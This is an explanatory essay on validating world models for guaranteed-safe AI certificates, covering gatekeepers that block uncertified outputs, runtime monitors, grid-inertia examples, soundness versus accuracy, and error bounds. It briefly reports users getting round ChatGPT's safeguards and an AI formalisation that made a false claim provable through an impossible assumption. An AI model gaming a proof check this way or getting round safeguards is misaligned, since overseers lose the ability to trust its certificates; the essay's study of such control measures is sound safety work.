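# Validating World Models for Internationally Certified Guaranteed-Safe AI

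## What a guaranteed-safe AI certificate claims

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Developers today judge a system mostly by testing it on many inputs, and release it if they find little enough bad behaviour. A guaranteed-safe system would instead come with a proof of safety, or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, covering every situation that a formal description of the system's surroundings allows. The standard statement of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

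Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing supports conclusions only about conditions like those tested. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles, so long as the roads stay the same. If human drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, the figure may no longer hold. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that a mathematical guarantee also rests on assumptions. They reply that every approach to safety does, and that theirs at least makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them.

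### The three parts

The *world model* contains the assumptions. It is a formal description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. (Researchers often use the same term for a different thing, a neural network's internal representation of its surroundings.) The *safety specification* formally defines which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification in that model. It produces a *certificate*, which is checkable evidence such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

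In the paper's formal version, what gets certified is a *policy* π, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. The world model is a function m that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here S, A and O are the sets of states, actions and observations, Δ stands for probability distributions, and P for sets of them. The model m can return a single distribution where the modellers know the probabilities. Otherwise it returns several, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Economists and statisticians call it Knightian uncertainty when nobody can assign a probability. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the greatest probability of harm that the model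 permits under that policy. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permissible range. Dalrymple and colleagues would like collective deliberation to settle how much risk is permissible.

The guarantee can vary in strength. It may be a proof that the policy never violates the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. The paper also allows estimates that converge on the true bound as the verifier gets more computing time. These are weaker because, whenever the computation stops, the true probability may still be above the estimate.

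ψ(π, m) describes the world only through the model m, so a certificate guarantees only that harm stays below the bound if the world behaves in one of the ways m allows. The paper's definition therefore also requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects, allowing more behaviour than the real environment will show, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality.

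### One output at the gate

A *gatekeeper* is a component that blocks an AI system's output unless it comes with a valid certificate. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made the gatekeeper central to a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has since changed the programme's direction. In his design, some AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, others search for proofs, and a training process turns a powerful model into a network that is easier to prove things about.

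One application he suggests is balancing an electricity grid, which a simplified example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts (MW) and now carries 70. Before any AI system acts, engineers write the world model and other people audit it. The model sets the line's limit at 100 MW and allows demand on the line to change by anything from −5 to +10 MW over the next hour, without assigning probabilities to the changes in that range. The specification requires the flow to stay at or below 100 MW for that hour.

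The AI system then proposes to route a further 15 MW over the line. A proof-searching model looks for a proof that the proposal meets the specification. It finds one easily because the worst case is 70 + 15 + 10 = 95. It writes the proof in a formal language and attaches it to the proposal. The gatekeeper runs a proof checker, which confirms that every step follows and that the theorem concerns this proposal, this world model and this specification. The gatekeeper then passes the proposal to the grid. If the AI system had proposed 25 MW, the worst case would have been 105, no valid proof would exist, and the gatekeeper would have rejected the proposal.

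Dalrymple and colleagues want the released system to have a runtime monitor that compares incoming observations with the model and triggers a fallback when they don't match. Switching the system off may be dangerous (their example is the controller of a moving car), so there has to be a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again. A shorter period also makes the proof easier.

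Now suppose the afternoon is hot. Power lines can carry less current in heat, so the true limit has dropped to 90 MW, but the model doesn't include temperature. The gatekeeper passes the same proposal with the same proof, and the line may overload even though every step of the proof is still correct.

### Why the model cannot be left out

For some properties, a proof about the AI system alone is enough. One is adversarial robustness, roughly the property that small malicious changes to an input do not change the output, because it concerns only inputs and outputs. Dalrymple argues that no physical kind of safety is like this. For example, stating formally that "the line does not overload" requires a small world model, with a variable for the flow, a variable for the limit, and a rule for how the AI system's output changes them.

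Specifying harm takes more than a few variables, because harm involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level for the situation, and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Applying this definition requires an agreed default and a causal model that can be run with and without the event. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex model is a challenge. Their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed model.

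### Checking a proof and checking a model

Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a program can check it mechanically by testing whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. Nobody therefore needs to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) applies this to language models, noting that if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A government could check a rival's certificate in the same way, by writing its own checker and running it on its own machines, without knowing anything about the AI system that found the proof.

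A checker takes the definitions as given, though, and the world model is a set of definitions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for the verification company Runtime Verification, points out that a passing proof leaves open whether the model represents the real system and whether the specification expresses what people wanted. It gives examples of both problems going undetected. In one, researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a formal model of the code that keeps copies of the database Etcd in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm from an academic paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

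Their other example comes from school algebra. An AI system had to formalise a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. World models can fail in the same way. In the formal definition above, if m returned an empty set of futures for some action, every statement about what happens after that action would hold for every future in the set, and the action would be provably safe.

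Engineers use *verification* to mean showing that a system meets its specification in the model, and *validation* to mean gathering evidence that the model fits the world. Validation requires measurements, experiments and people who know the field well enough to notice what is missing from the model. Dalrymple accepts this, and wants teams of humans to audit the models because everything else in the certification depends on those models. He also wants a modelling language that the auditors can read.

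### Proofs for 123 libraries

The effort required to write proofs used to be a strong objection to this approach. Tolmach and Klaus cite the microkernel seL4, the core of an operating system, which has only about 8,700 lines of code but took experts years to verify. For software, this objection is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the scale in its title. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

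The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that "fuzzes" open-source software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test can try only some inputs. The team turned 239 of these test programs into theorems, each stating that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, patching some bugs it found along the way, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

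This is close to a small guaranteed-safe certificate. The specification is the absence of crashes, and the world model is a formal description of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed memory budget and a single-threaded program in one self-contained file. The theorems apply only within that description, so they do not cover the same library inside a multi-threaded program, on the x86 chips found in most servers, or at an entry point that nobody specified. EconoTimes notes that they also do not establish that the libraries are free of other bugs.

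Other teams have already extended some of these boundaries. Eight days after Anthropic's post, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole behaviour of one x86 program running as a Linux process. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of security properties for the unmodified reference code of Signal's messaging protocol, on a model of 64-bit Arm processors. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. A sceptical outsider can leave the proof to the checker, but somebody still has to read those 26,000 lines or take them on trust. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers the trusted part of such projects still huge and would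 like people to name the properties proved instead of saying "formally verified software".

Processors are also easy to model, because people designed and documented them, and anyone can run the model and a real chip on the same inputs and compare the results. Dalrymple and colleagues list medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate among the applications of guaranteed-safe AI. For these, the world model would have to describe the human body, or how the climate responds to deliberate intervention.

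### The case for international certification

Dalrymple and colleagues also see a diplomatic use for certificates. A certificate shows that a system conforms to a specification that all parties can audit, and the parties need very little trust in one another to accept it. They point to nuclear treaties, which they say owe much to each side's ability to verify that the others were not using nuclear activities for military purposes. The parallel is only partial, because those treaties relied on states verifying each other's conduct, while an AI certificate would also require them to accept a prediction.

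No international scheme of this kind exists. The argument for one needs four premises:

1. Anyone can check the proof.
2. The world model covers every effect relevant to the specification.
3. Each state can satisfy itself of that coverage without trusting the other.
4. The states have reason to adopt the same model and to keep it current.

If all four hold and each state deploys the system it certified, each state can rely on the other's certificates.

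It is close to settled that anyone can check a proof, and the software projects of 2026 suggest that producing proofs will also be feasible, at least where a good model exists. The difficulty lies with the model. Two states could examine one in good faith and both overlook the same effect. Even if the model is complete, one state might be unable to confirm it because the measurements come from the other's power grid or laboratories. A state might even be convinced that a model is sound and still prefer a different one, because the choice of model affects which systems pass and whose industry has to wait.

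Dalrymple offers a simple game-theoretic account of why states might cooperate, in which their willingness depends on how many years the research would take and how much of unconstrained AI's economic value the safeguarded systems would retain. This account addresses whether states would choose safeguarded AI, but not whether they would agree on one world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so even a model that covered everything relevant when two states adopted it would later need revising, and both states would have to accept the revision.

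## What makes a world model valid

No world model matches the world exactly, so a validity test has to distinguish mismatches that invalidate a safety proof from harmless ones. An electricity grid is a convenient example because a small model of it needs only one formula and anyone can check the numbers.

### A grid that loses a power station

The large generators on a European grid spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 Hz. If a power station suddenly disconnects, the others at first make up the missing power out of the energy of their own rotation. They slow down and the frequency falls, at a rate in hertz per second of roughly

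f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power, S the capacity of the generators and H their inertia. Engineers measure inertia in seconds, as the time the generators could deliver their full capacity using only the energy of their rotation.

Suppose a grid with 100 GW of capacity loses 3 GW, and the operator wants the frequency to stay above 49 Hz. That is also the floor in Fingrid's *Requirements for minimum inertia in the Nordic power system* (2025), a document from Finland's grid operator. If the fall continues at its initial rate, the time left before the frequency reaches 49 Hz depends only on H:

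| Inertia H (seconds) | Fall (Hz per second) | Time to reach 49 Hz (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.13 |

Suppose an AI system proposes a controller that makes up the whole loss after 5 seconds. The controller can be proved safe in a model with H = 5, because the frequency has dropped only to 49.25 Hz by then. It can't be proved safe in a model with H = 2.5, because the frequency falls below 49 Hz after 3.3 seconds and reaches 48.5 Hz by the time the controller acts. A gatekeeper that relies on the H = 5 model will approve the controller even on a day when the real inertia is 2.5.

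### Accuracy, precision, soundness and completeness

Suppose the real inertia, H, is 5 seconds in 99 hours out of 100 and 2.5 seconds in the remaining hour. A model with H fixed at 5 seconds has high *predictive accuracy*, since its predictions are nearly always right. It also has high *precision*, since it allows only a single value. But it is not *sound*, because a sound model never rules out anything that can really happen, and this one rules out an inertia of 2.5 seconds.

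Another model puts H anywhere from 2 to 6. It is less precise, and a forecast based on its midpoint of 4 would be off by a full second in 99 of every 100 hours. The model is sound but lacks *completeness*, which means that one can derive from the model everything that is true of the system. The 5-second controller would be safe in most hours, but one cannot derive that from a range of 2 to 6, so the gatekeeper always rejects the controller.

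For a safety proof, an unsound model is much worse than an incomplete one. An incomplete model leads the gatekeeper to reject controllers that would have worked, which is wasteful, but the certificates it accepts remain valid. An unsound model leads it to accept controllers that fail. A proof covers every behaviour the model allows, so if the model is sound, the proof also covers everything the real grid can do. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a model can be right nearly always and still omit the case that causes a blackout.

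Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition formally for a single step. We can describe a system's next state by letting the real system take the step and describing the result, or by describing the current state and letting the model take the step. The model is a *sound abstraction* if its step allows every result that the real step can produce. By induction, a model that is sound for each step is sound for any number of steps. The condition does not require much detail. For example, a model that omits voltage can be sound for a specification about frequency, as long as its ranges are wide enough to cover every effect of voltage on frequency.

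Research on learned world models mostly aims at accuracy. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes that such models usually leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal dependencies. Her example is a model that learns that poor visibility is correlated with a higher risk of collision. An engineer making a safety case has to know how a drop in visibility affects safety, which the correlation alone can't establish. If human drivers slow down in fog, for instance, the records may show few collisions in fog, which would be misleading about a car that kept its speed. A gatekeeper always needs causal knowledge, because it has to establish what will happen if it lets an output through.

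### Probabilities where there is evidence for them

A range like 2 to 6 doesn't assign probabilities to its values, but modellers often have probabilities for other parts of the system. They can use both the range and the probabilities because a world model is formally defined as a function that returns a *set* of probability distributions.

Suppose that, based on records, the chance of losing 3 GW in any given hour is 1 in 1,000. Tests of a new controller show that it responds within 2.6 seconds 99 times out of 100 and within 5 seconds otherwise, regardless of the state of the grid. But nobody can put a probability on the inertia, which depends on the weather, prices and which plants their owners choose to run. The model therefore has one probability distribution for each value of H from 2 to 6, and the verifier looks for the worst. With H = 2, the frequency reaches 49 Hz only if the loss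 coincides with a slow response, and the probability of that is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per hour. With H at 3.75 or more, even the slow response is fast enough. The bound on the certificate is therefore 1 in 100,000 per hour.

The modellers could instead have assumed that all values of the inertia H from 2 to 6 were equally likely. The calculated risk would then fall to about 1 in 229,000, but only because of that guess. If H stayed near 2 for a month, the real risk that month would be more than twice the certified risk.

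The same method can be applied to people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For example, a model of an electricity grid could let consumers switch appliances on and off in any pattern up to some total demand, without explaining why they do so.

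### When caution leaves nothing to certify

If H can be anywhere from 2 to 6, the proof has to work for H = 2, which gives a controller 2.67 seconds to respond. (Rounding up to 2.7 would let the frequency fall to 48.99 Hz.) If the modellers are unsure about the low end, they could extend the range almost to zero. But at H = 0.1 a controller has only about an eighth of a second, and as H shrinks further, the time becomes too short for any controller to pass. The model is even more certain to be sound than before, but it is too cautious to use.

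Anyone can make a model sound by widening its ranges, but it is hard to find evidence that justifies narrowing them again. In this example, the result depends on the lowest value of H that the model allows. Fingrid notes that reserves with an activation time of one second begin to affect the frequency after roughly two seconds. Even if such reserves made up the entire loss at that moment, they would be in time only if H were at least 1.5. If the model allows any lower value, it cannot be used to show that these reserves are sufficient.

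A floor of 2 seconds for inertia is realistic, but it is a target that a grid may not always meet. Energy Storage Europe's *Ensuring System Stability in Europe* (2026), a position paper from an industry association, reports that inertia is declining as wind and solar plants, which connect through electronic inverters, join the grid. It cites a recommendation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, that every member state aim for at least 2 seconds for at least half of the year by 2035. A country could meet that target and still be below 2 seconds for the other half of the year. The range from 2 to 6 seconds would then be sound only within a limited *domain of validity*, the conditions for which there is evidence that the model holds, and somebody would have to check hour by hour whether the grid was inside it.

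Operators can also make the lower limit true by keeping enough heavy machines spinning. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers have written adequate models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers. Where engineers rely on control, the limit in the model is partly a promise by the operator, and the certificate is only as reliable as that promise. A foreign government may find it easier to check a measurement than to count on another country's grid operator for the next ten years.

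### Six levels of world model

How such evidence could be gathered depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

At level 0 there is no world model. The assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system, so developers cannot validate them separately and can only test the system itself.

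A level 1 model is a black-box simulator, such as a neural network trained to predict what happens next. Validating it means comparing its predictions with data it did not learn from. For the grid, engineers could feed it data from the minutes before past disconnections and compare the frequency curves it produces with the recorded ones. Good results would be evidence of accuracy under past conditions. They could not support a claim such as "inertia never falls below 2 seconds", because no auditor could tell whether or where the network represents that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that many machine-learning methods tend to produce wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations.

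At level 2, a learned system produces many candidate causal models and estimates P(T | D), the Bayesian probability of each model T given the data D. Calculating this exactly is usually infeasible, but some approximations improve with more computing. To validate the system, auditors can take models written by people, such as those in the scientific literature, and check that it gives them enough probability. For example, they might test whether it still gives H = 2 a non-negligible probability after a long run of data with H near 5. This check is sensible, but it covers only models that somebody has already thought of. Extra computing also will not help if the system cannot express the right model.

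Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have audited in full. Machine learning may have produced the drafts, for example by using a language model to write probabilistic programs (programs that include random choices). As in an unusually thorough peer review, the experts check what supports every variable, causal link and range. The grid formula with H from 2 to 6 would reach this level once somebody had checked that the lower bound of 2 was well justified. Experts with the same training may still miss the same errors.

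At level 4, the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics, so part of validation consists of checking that proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, falls outside those domains but seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to keep the system inside those domains. Proofs of this kind would take immense amounts of computing. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce this by building models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

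Even a perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to work out every fact a world model needs. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on what is in human cells, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can deduce this from physical laws alone. Similarly, mechanics gives the formula for the falling frequency but not the number of generators running this afternoon. Such facts have to come from observation, with suitable allowance for uncertainty.

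Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world. There is no environment to validate, but very few physical safety properties hold this broadly. "The frequency stays above 49 Hz" does not, because in some possible worlds the generators have no inertia. Level 5 is in effect the over-cautious grid model extended to allow every behaviour.

A single system can combine models at different levels, such as a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A proof that uses both is no more trustworthy than the weaker model.

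### The objection from open systems

Someone eventually has to compare a model's claims about the environment with observations. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that no amount of agreement with observations can show a model of a natural system to be true. Their cases come from groundwater and geochemistry, and include models of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to bury nuclear waste and needed to show that it would be safe. Oreskes and her colleagues expect the same to apply to many biological, economic and AI models.

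They use "verify" in its everyday sense of showing that something is true, and they hold that this is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the description can interfere. Mathematics and logic are closed, so they accept that one can verify an algorithm, and their argument does not apply to proof checkers. Natural systems are open. One of their examples is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper". It rains, but the speaker is out because her mother has died, which her sincere but incomplete statement did not account for.

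Models of nature are also open for more ordinary reasons. Modellers know the inputs only partly. They measure rock at one scale and model it at another, and their measurements already depend on theories about the instruments. Concluding that a model is correct because it fits the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If someone stays at home whenever it rains, finding them at home does not show that it is raining.

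More than one model can fit the same data, and two errors can cancel out. Suppose engineers watch a power station disconnect and see the frequency fall by 0.15 Hz per second. They believe the station was supplying 3 GW and use the grid formula to conclude that H is 5. In fact it was supplying 1.5 GW and H is 2.5, which produces the same fall. The model matches the record, but when the grid later loses 3 GW, the frequency falls twice as fast as the model predicts.

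According to Oreskes and colleagues, observations can *confirm* a model by degree. The more numerous and varied the tests a model passes, the more likely it is that the idea behind it is sound. They also cite a review of five studies that checked the forecasts of supposedly validated groundwater models. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. The studies are few and decades old. The models usually failed because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it changed in a way they had not anticipated. Some modellers had calibrated their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

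Scientists have never agreed on the terminology of model validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found authors who considered validation essential, others who thought it impossible, and others who held that models can only be invalidated. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, writing about physical events, judged that the code and the solutions can be checked with high confidence, and that validating the mathematical model is the major bottleneck. Oreskes and colleagues consider validation in the engineers' sense possible, but they would call it confirmation and would object to anyone who declared the result "validated" and stopped testing.

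### How far wider ranges answer it

An over-approximation does not have to be true in every detail, which answers much of the objection. If several models fit the data equally well, the modellers can include them all in the set, and the proof has to hold for each. If they know an input only roughly, they can give it a range. In the example with the cancelling errors, cautious engineers would have included every pair of values for lost power and inertia that could produce a fall of 0.15 Hz per second. The set would have contained the pair with H = 2.5, so the 5-second controller would have failed the proof for a 3 GW loss.

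A range is also a claim about the world. "Inertia is never below 2 seconds" is a universal statement about an open system, and ten thousand hours of observations above 2 seconds confirm it without proving it. It is a much safer claim than "inertia is 5 seconds", and a competent engineer might have excellent grounds for it, but observation can't prove either one. Over-approximation replaces an equation that is almost certainly false with an inequality that may well be true, and the certificate depends on that inequality.

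Modellers can also include only the alternatives they think of. Oreskes and colleagues mention the similar animals of Africa and South America, which scientists once considered equally good evidence for continental drift and for vanished land bridges. A careful modeller who knew both theories could have included both. Before anyone had proposed continental drift, the set of alternatives would have contained only land bridges, and considering a wider range of bridge lengths would not have helped.

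One compromise is to validate a model only for a particular process, site and range of conditions. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang proposed something like this, and Oreskes and colleagues reply that the data still leave the model underdetermined within that range. They also note, as Tsang did, that the range in which a model is good enough depends on how good it has to be. If the data cannot support the original requirement, somebody may have to replace it with a more achievable one, and Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is acceptable. On the grid, lowering the floor from 49 to 48.5 Hz would let the 5-second controller just pass with H = 2.5. Engineers might have good reasons for that change, or they might make it to meet a certification deadline.

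The objection rules out certainty about the world, which a certificate never offered. It does not settle whether the evidence for a given range can be strong enough to act on, which varies a great deal from one system to another.

### The dispute over useful sound models

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape, but does not believe its central claims. In an early 2025 exchange with Nora Ammann, one of the paper's contributors, he called it risible to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, meaning ones narrow enough for something useful to pass. He also complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but justify the work's importance by the need for rigorous guarantees for current and near-future AI, much of which works in natural language. He added that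 anyone who really believed in the guarantee would see no point in planning for runtime monitors, and that he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it lost him a bet. Another sceptic in the exchange asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

Ammann replies that critics demand too much of the model, which must be true but need not be exact or include every microscopic detail. For many specifications, it is enough to predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving its actual value. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model, but the researchers found that approximating it with three extra springs in the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She concedes that this abstraction has no certified error bound,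 so it is an example of a useful model but not yet of a sound one.

Her most ambitious example is a virus. Predicting the course of an infection would take an impossible amount of measurement. But to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she argues, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also exclude some helpful gene therapies, since over-approximation usually rules out some safe cases. It has the right form because it replaces an infeasible prediction with a limited number of checks. However, it works only if the list of proteins is complete and the model of how they interact is sound.

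Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans with high reliability, and that if a system can do that, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a certifier needs a model that includes every way the plan could go wrong, in a form that people can audit. A planner can succeed with a less complete model, since it only has to find one plan that works and can correct its course along the way.

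The two sides disagree less about scope than their language suggests. Ammann thinks the approach best suits domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not think it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that it suits closed, well-understood domains. The machine-checked software proofs of 2026 show that useful sound models exist for processors, which were never in dispute. The remaining disagreement is about the domains in between, where the science is good but the system is open. A demonstration in one of those domains would count for more than further argument.

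Ammann now directs the ARIA programme that Dalrymple designed, and her revised plan of May 2026 still lists grid modelling as a possible application. For the climate, epidemics and the economy, she wants models that are more formal and easier to audit, "not certified autonomy", and expects that this may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so a proof of consistency could not serve as a safety certificate for an AI system that acts on the climate.

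## How small errors in the model weaken the guarantee

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification over n steps in the model, then the system should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound can be low over a long run even when ε is tiny. If ε is one in a million, for example, the bound falls to about 37% over a million steps.

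### Deriving the bound

Take a model that lists the possible outcomes of every action in every state, and call a step a "miss" if the real outcome is not on the list. If none of the n steps is a miss, the real course of events is one that the model allows, and the proof covers all of those. The specification can therefore fail only if there is at least one miss. (Many misses do no harm, so the true risk may be lower.)

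The probability of getting through n steps without a miss is a product:

P(no miss) = P(none at step 1) × P(none at step 2, given none before) × … × P(none at step n, given none before)

If every factor is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)^n.

The misses do not have to be independent for this argument to hold. Their probability can depend on the weather or on the system's earlier actions, as long as it never exceeds ε, whatever has happened so far. A bound on the average probability is not enough. Suppose a valve sticks exactly once in every million steps, at a random moment. Before the run starts, the probability of it sticking at any given step is one in a million. But a run of a million steps always contains a failure, while the formula would give a 37% chance of none. The formula fails here because the probability does not stay below ε throughout the run. If the valve has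 not stuck before the last step, it is certain to stick then.

Even if only the average miss probabilities are known, adding them shows that the probability of at least one miss is at most nε. When nε is small, the two results hardly differ. The condition matters more for the evidence, which has to show that ε holds in every situation the system might get into, including those its own actions cause.

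Many certificates also allow a small probability of harm, δ, within the model. Real harm then happens either without a miss, which has probability at most δ, or after one, which has probability at most nε:

P(harm) ≤ δ + nε

The certificate in the grid example allowed δ = 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the controller makes a decision every second, an ε of about 3 in a billion is enough to double that risk.

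### The simulation lemma

"Wrong" needs a different definition when the model gives probabilities. If a model assigns a 1% chance to a slow response and the real chance is 1.2%, no single outcome contradicts it. For such models, ε is the largest difference between the model's probability and the real one for any event at the next step. We can then think of the model and reality as agreeing with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, and the same argument applies.

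In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error, a result of this kind is called a simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved the original in 2002. It states that if a model's transition probabilities and rewards are close enough to the real ones, every policy earns nearly the same expected reward over T steps in the model as in reality. In their proof, the permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/T², and the number of visits to each state that is sufficient to reach that accuracy grows in proportion to T⁴, so doubling T multiplies that number by sixteen, other things being equal.

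Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the usual form of the lemma overstates the damage. It lets the model misplace a new share of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^t, the same expression as in the footnote. For properties that either hold or fail, Bian and Abate (2017) proved in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* that the probability of any property over k steps differs between two suitably close systems by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

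Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about the system. Bian and Abate compare a system that never fails with one that fails with probability ε at each step, and the difference between them is exactly as large as the bound allows. In other cases the error is smaller than the bound. When they simplified an invented weather model by dividing humidity into 1,000 bands, the calculated chance of two rainy days in a row within three days was off by about 0.0004, well inside the permitted margin.

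The result also depends on how "close" is defined. In a row of states, the chance of failing at the next step can rise from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, even if it differs by no more than ε between neighbours. Some earlier papers used a weaker definition of closeness, under which a model may confuse any two states connected by a chain of neighbours. Bian and Abate show that such a model can place the system at the safe end of the row when it is really at the other end, and so give probability 0 to a failure that is certain to happen within two steps.

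### A decision every second

The table gives the guarantee (1 − ε)^n for a system that makes one decision per second.

| ε per step | One hour | A million steps (11.6 days) | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.6% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.96% | 90% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.996% | 99.0% | 73% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9996% | 99.9% | 97% |

A model that is wrong once in a million steps, which would be remarkable accuracy in most sciences, supports only a 37% guarantee over less than two weeks. A 99.9% guarantee over the same period needs a per-step error rate, ε, of about one in a billion.

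Making decisions less often does not solve the problem. A system that decides once an hour takes only 278 steps in 11.6 days, but its model has to be right about a whole hour at each step. The guarantee depends on nε, the expected number of misses over n steps if every step carries the full risk ε. Running more copies of a system also increases n. A thousand copies that each take one step a second will together take a million steps in under 17 minutes.

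### Ninety-five years without a miss

One way to establish ε is to compare the model with reality many times and count the misses. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 95% gives N ≈ 3/p. So after N trials without a miss, one can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

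Establishing an ε of one in a billion with 95% confidence takes three billion trials without a miss, or 95 years at one trial per second. A single miss raises this to about 150 years. Reaching 99.9% confidence in ε, to match the 99.9% guarantee, would take about 219 years without a miss.

The same arithmetic shows how long a guarantee a given record can support. If N steps without a miss put ε below 3/N, then nε stays below 0.001 for only N/3,000 steps. A year of second-by-second records without a miss therefore supports a 99.9% guarantee lasting just under three hours.

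Testers can try to save time by running many copies at once. A thousand identical systems would complete three billion trials in 35 days, which may be practical for valves or computer chips. But there is only one global climate, and engineers learn much less from one heatwave that hits a thousand substations on the same afternoon than they would from a thousand separate heatwaves. Butler and Finelli give a stricter example, a flight system whose probability of failure over ten hours must not exceed one in a billion. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years.

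Testers can also try to run trials faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that software that receives one input a day in service could reach the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. This works for software, but testers can't speed up a river or a patient. A simulator can run faster, but it is itself a model, so agreement with it is not evidence about the world.

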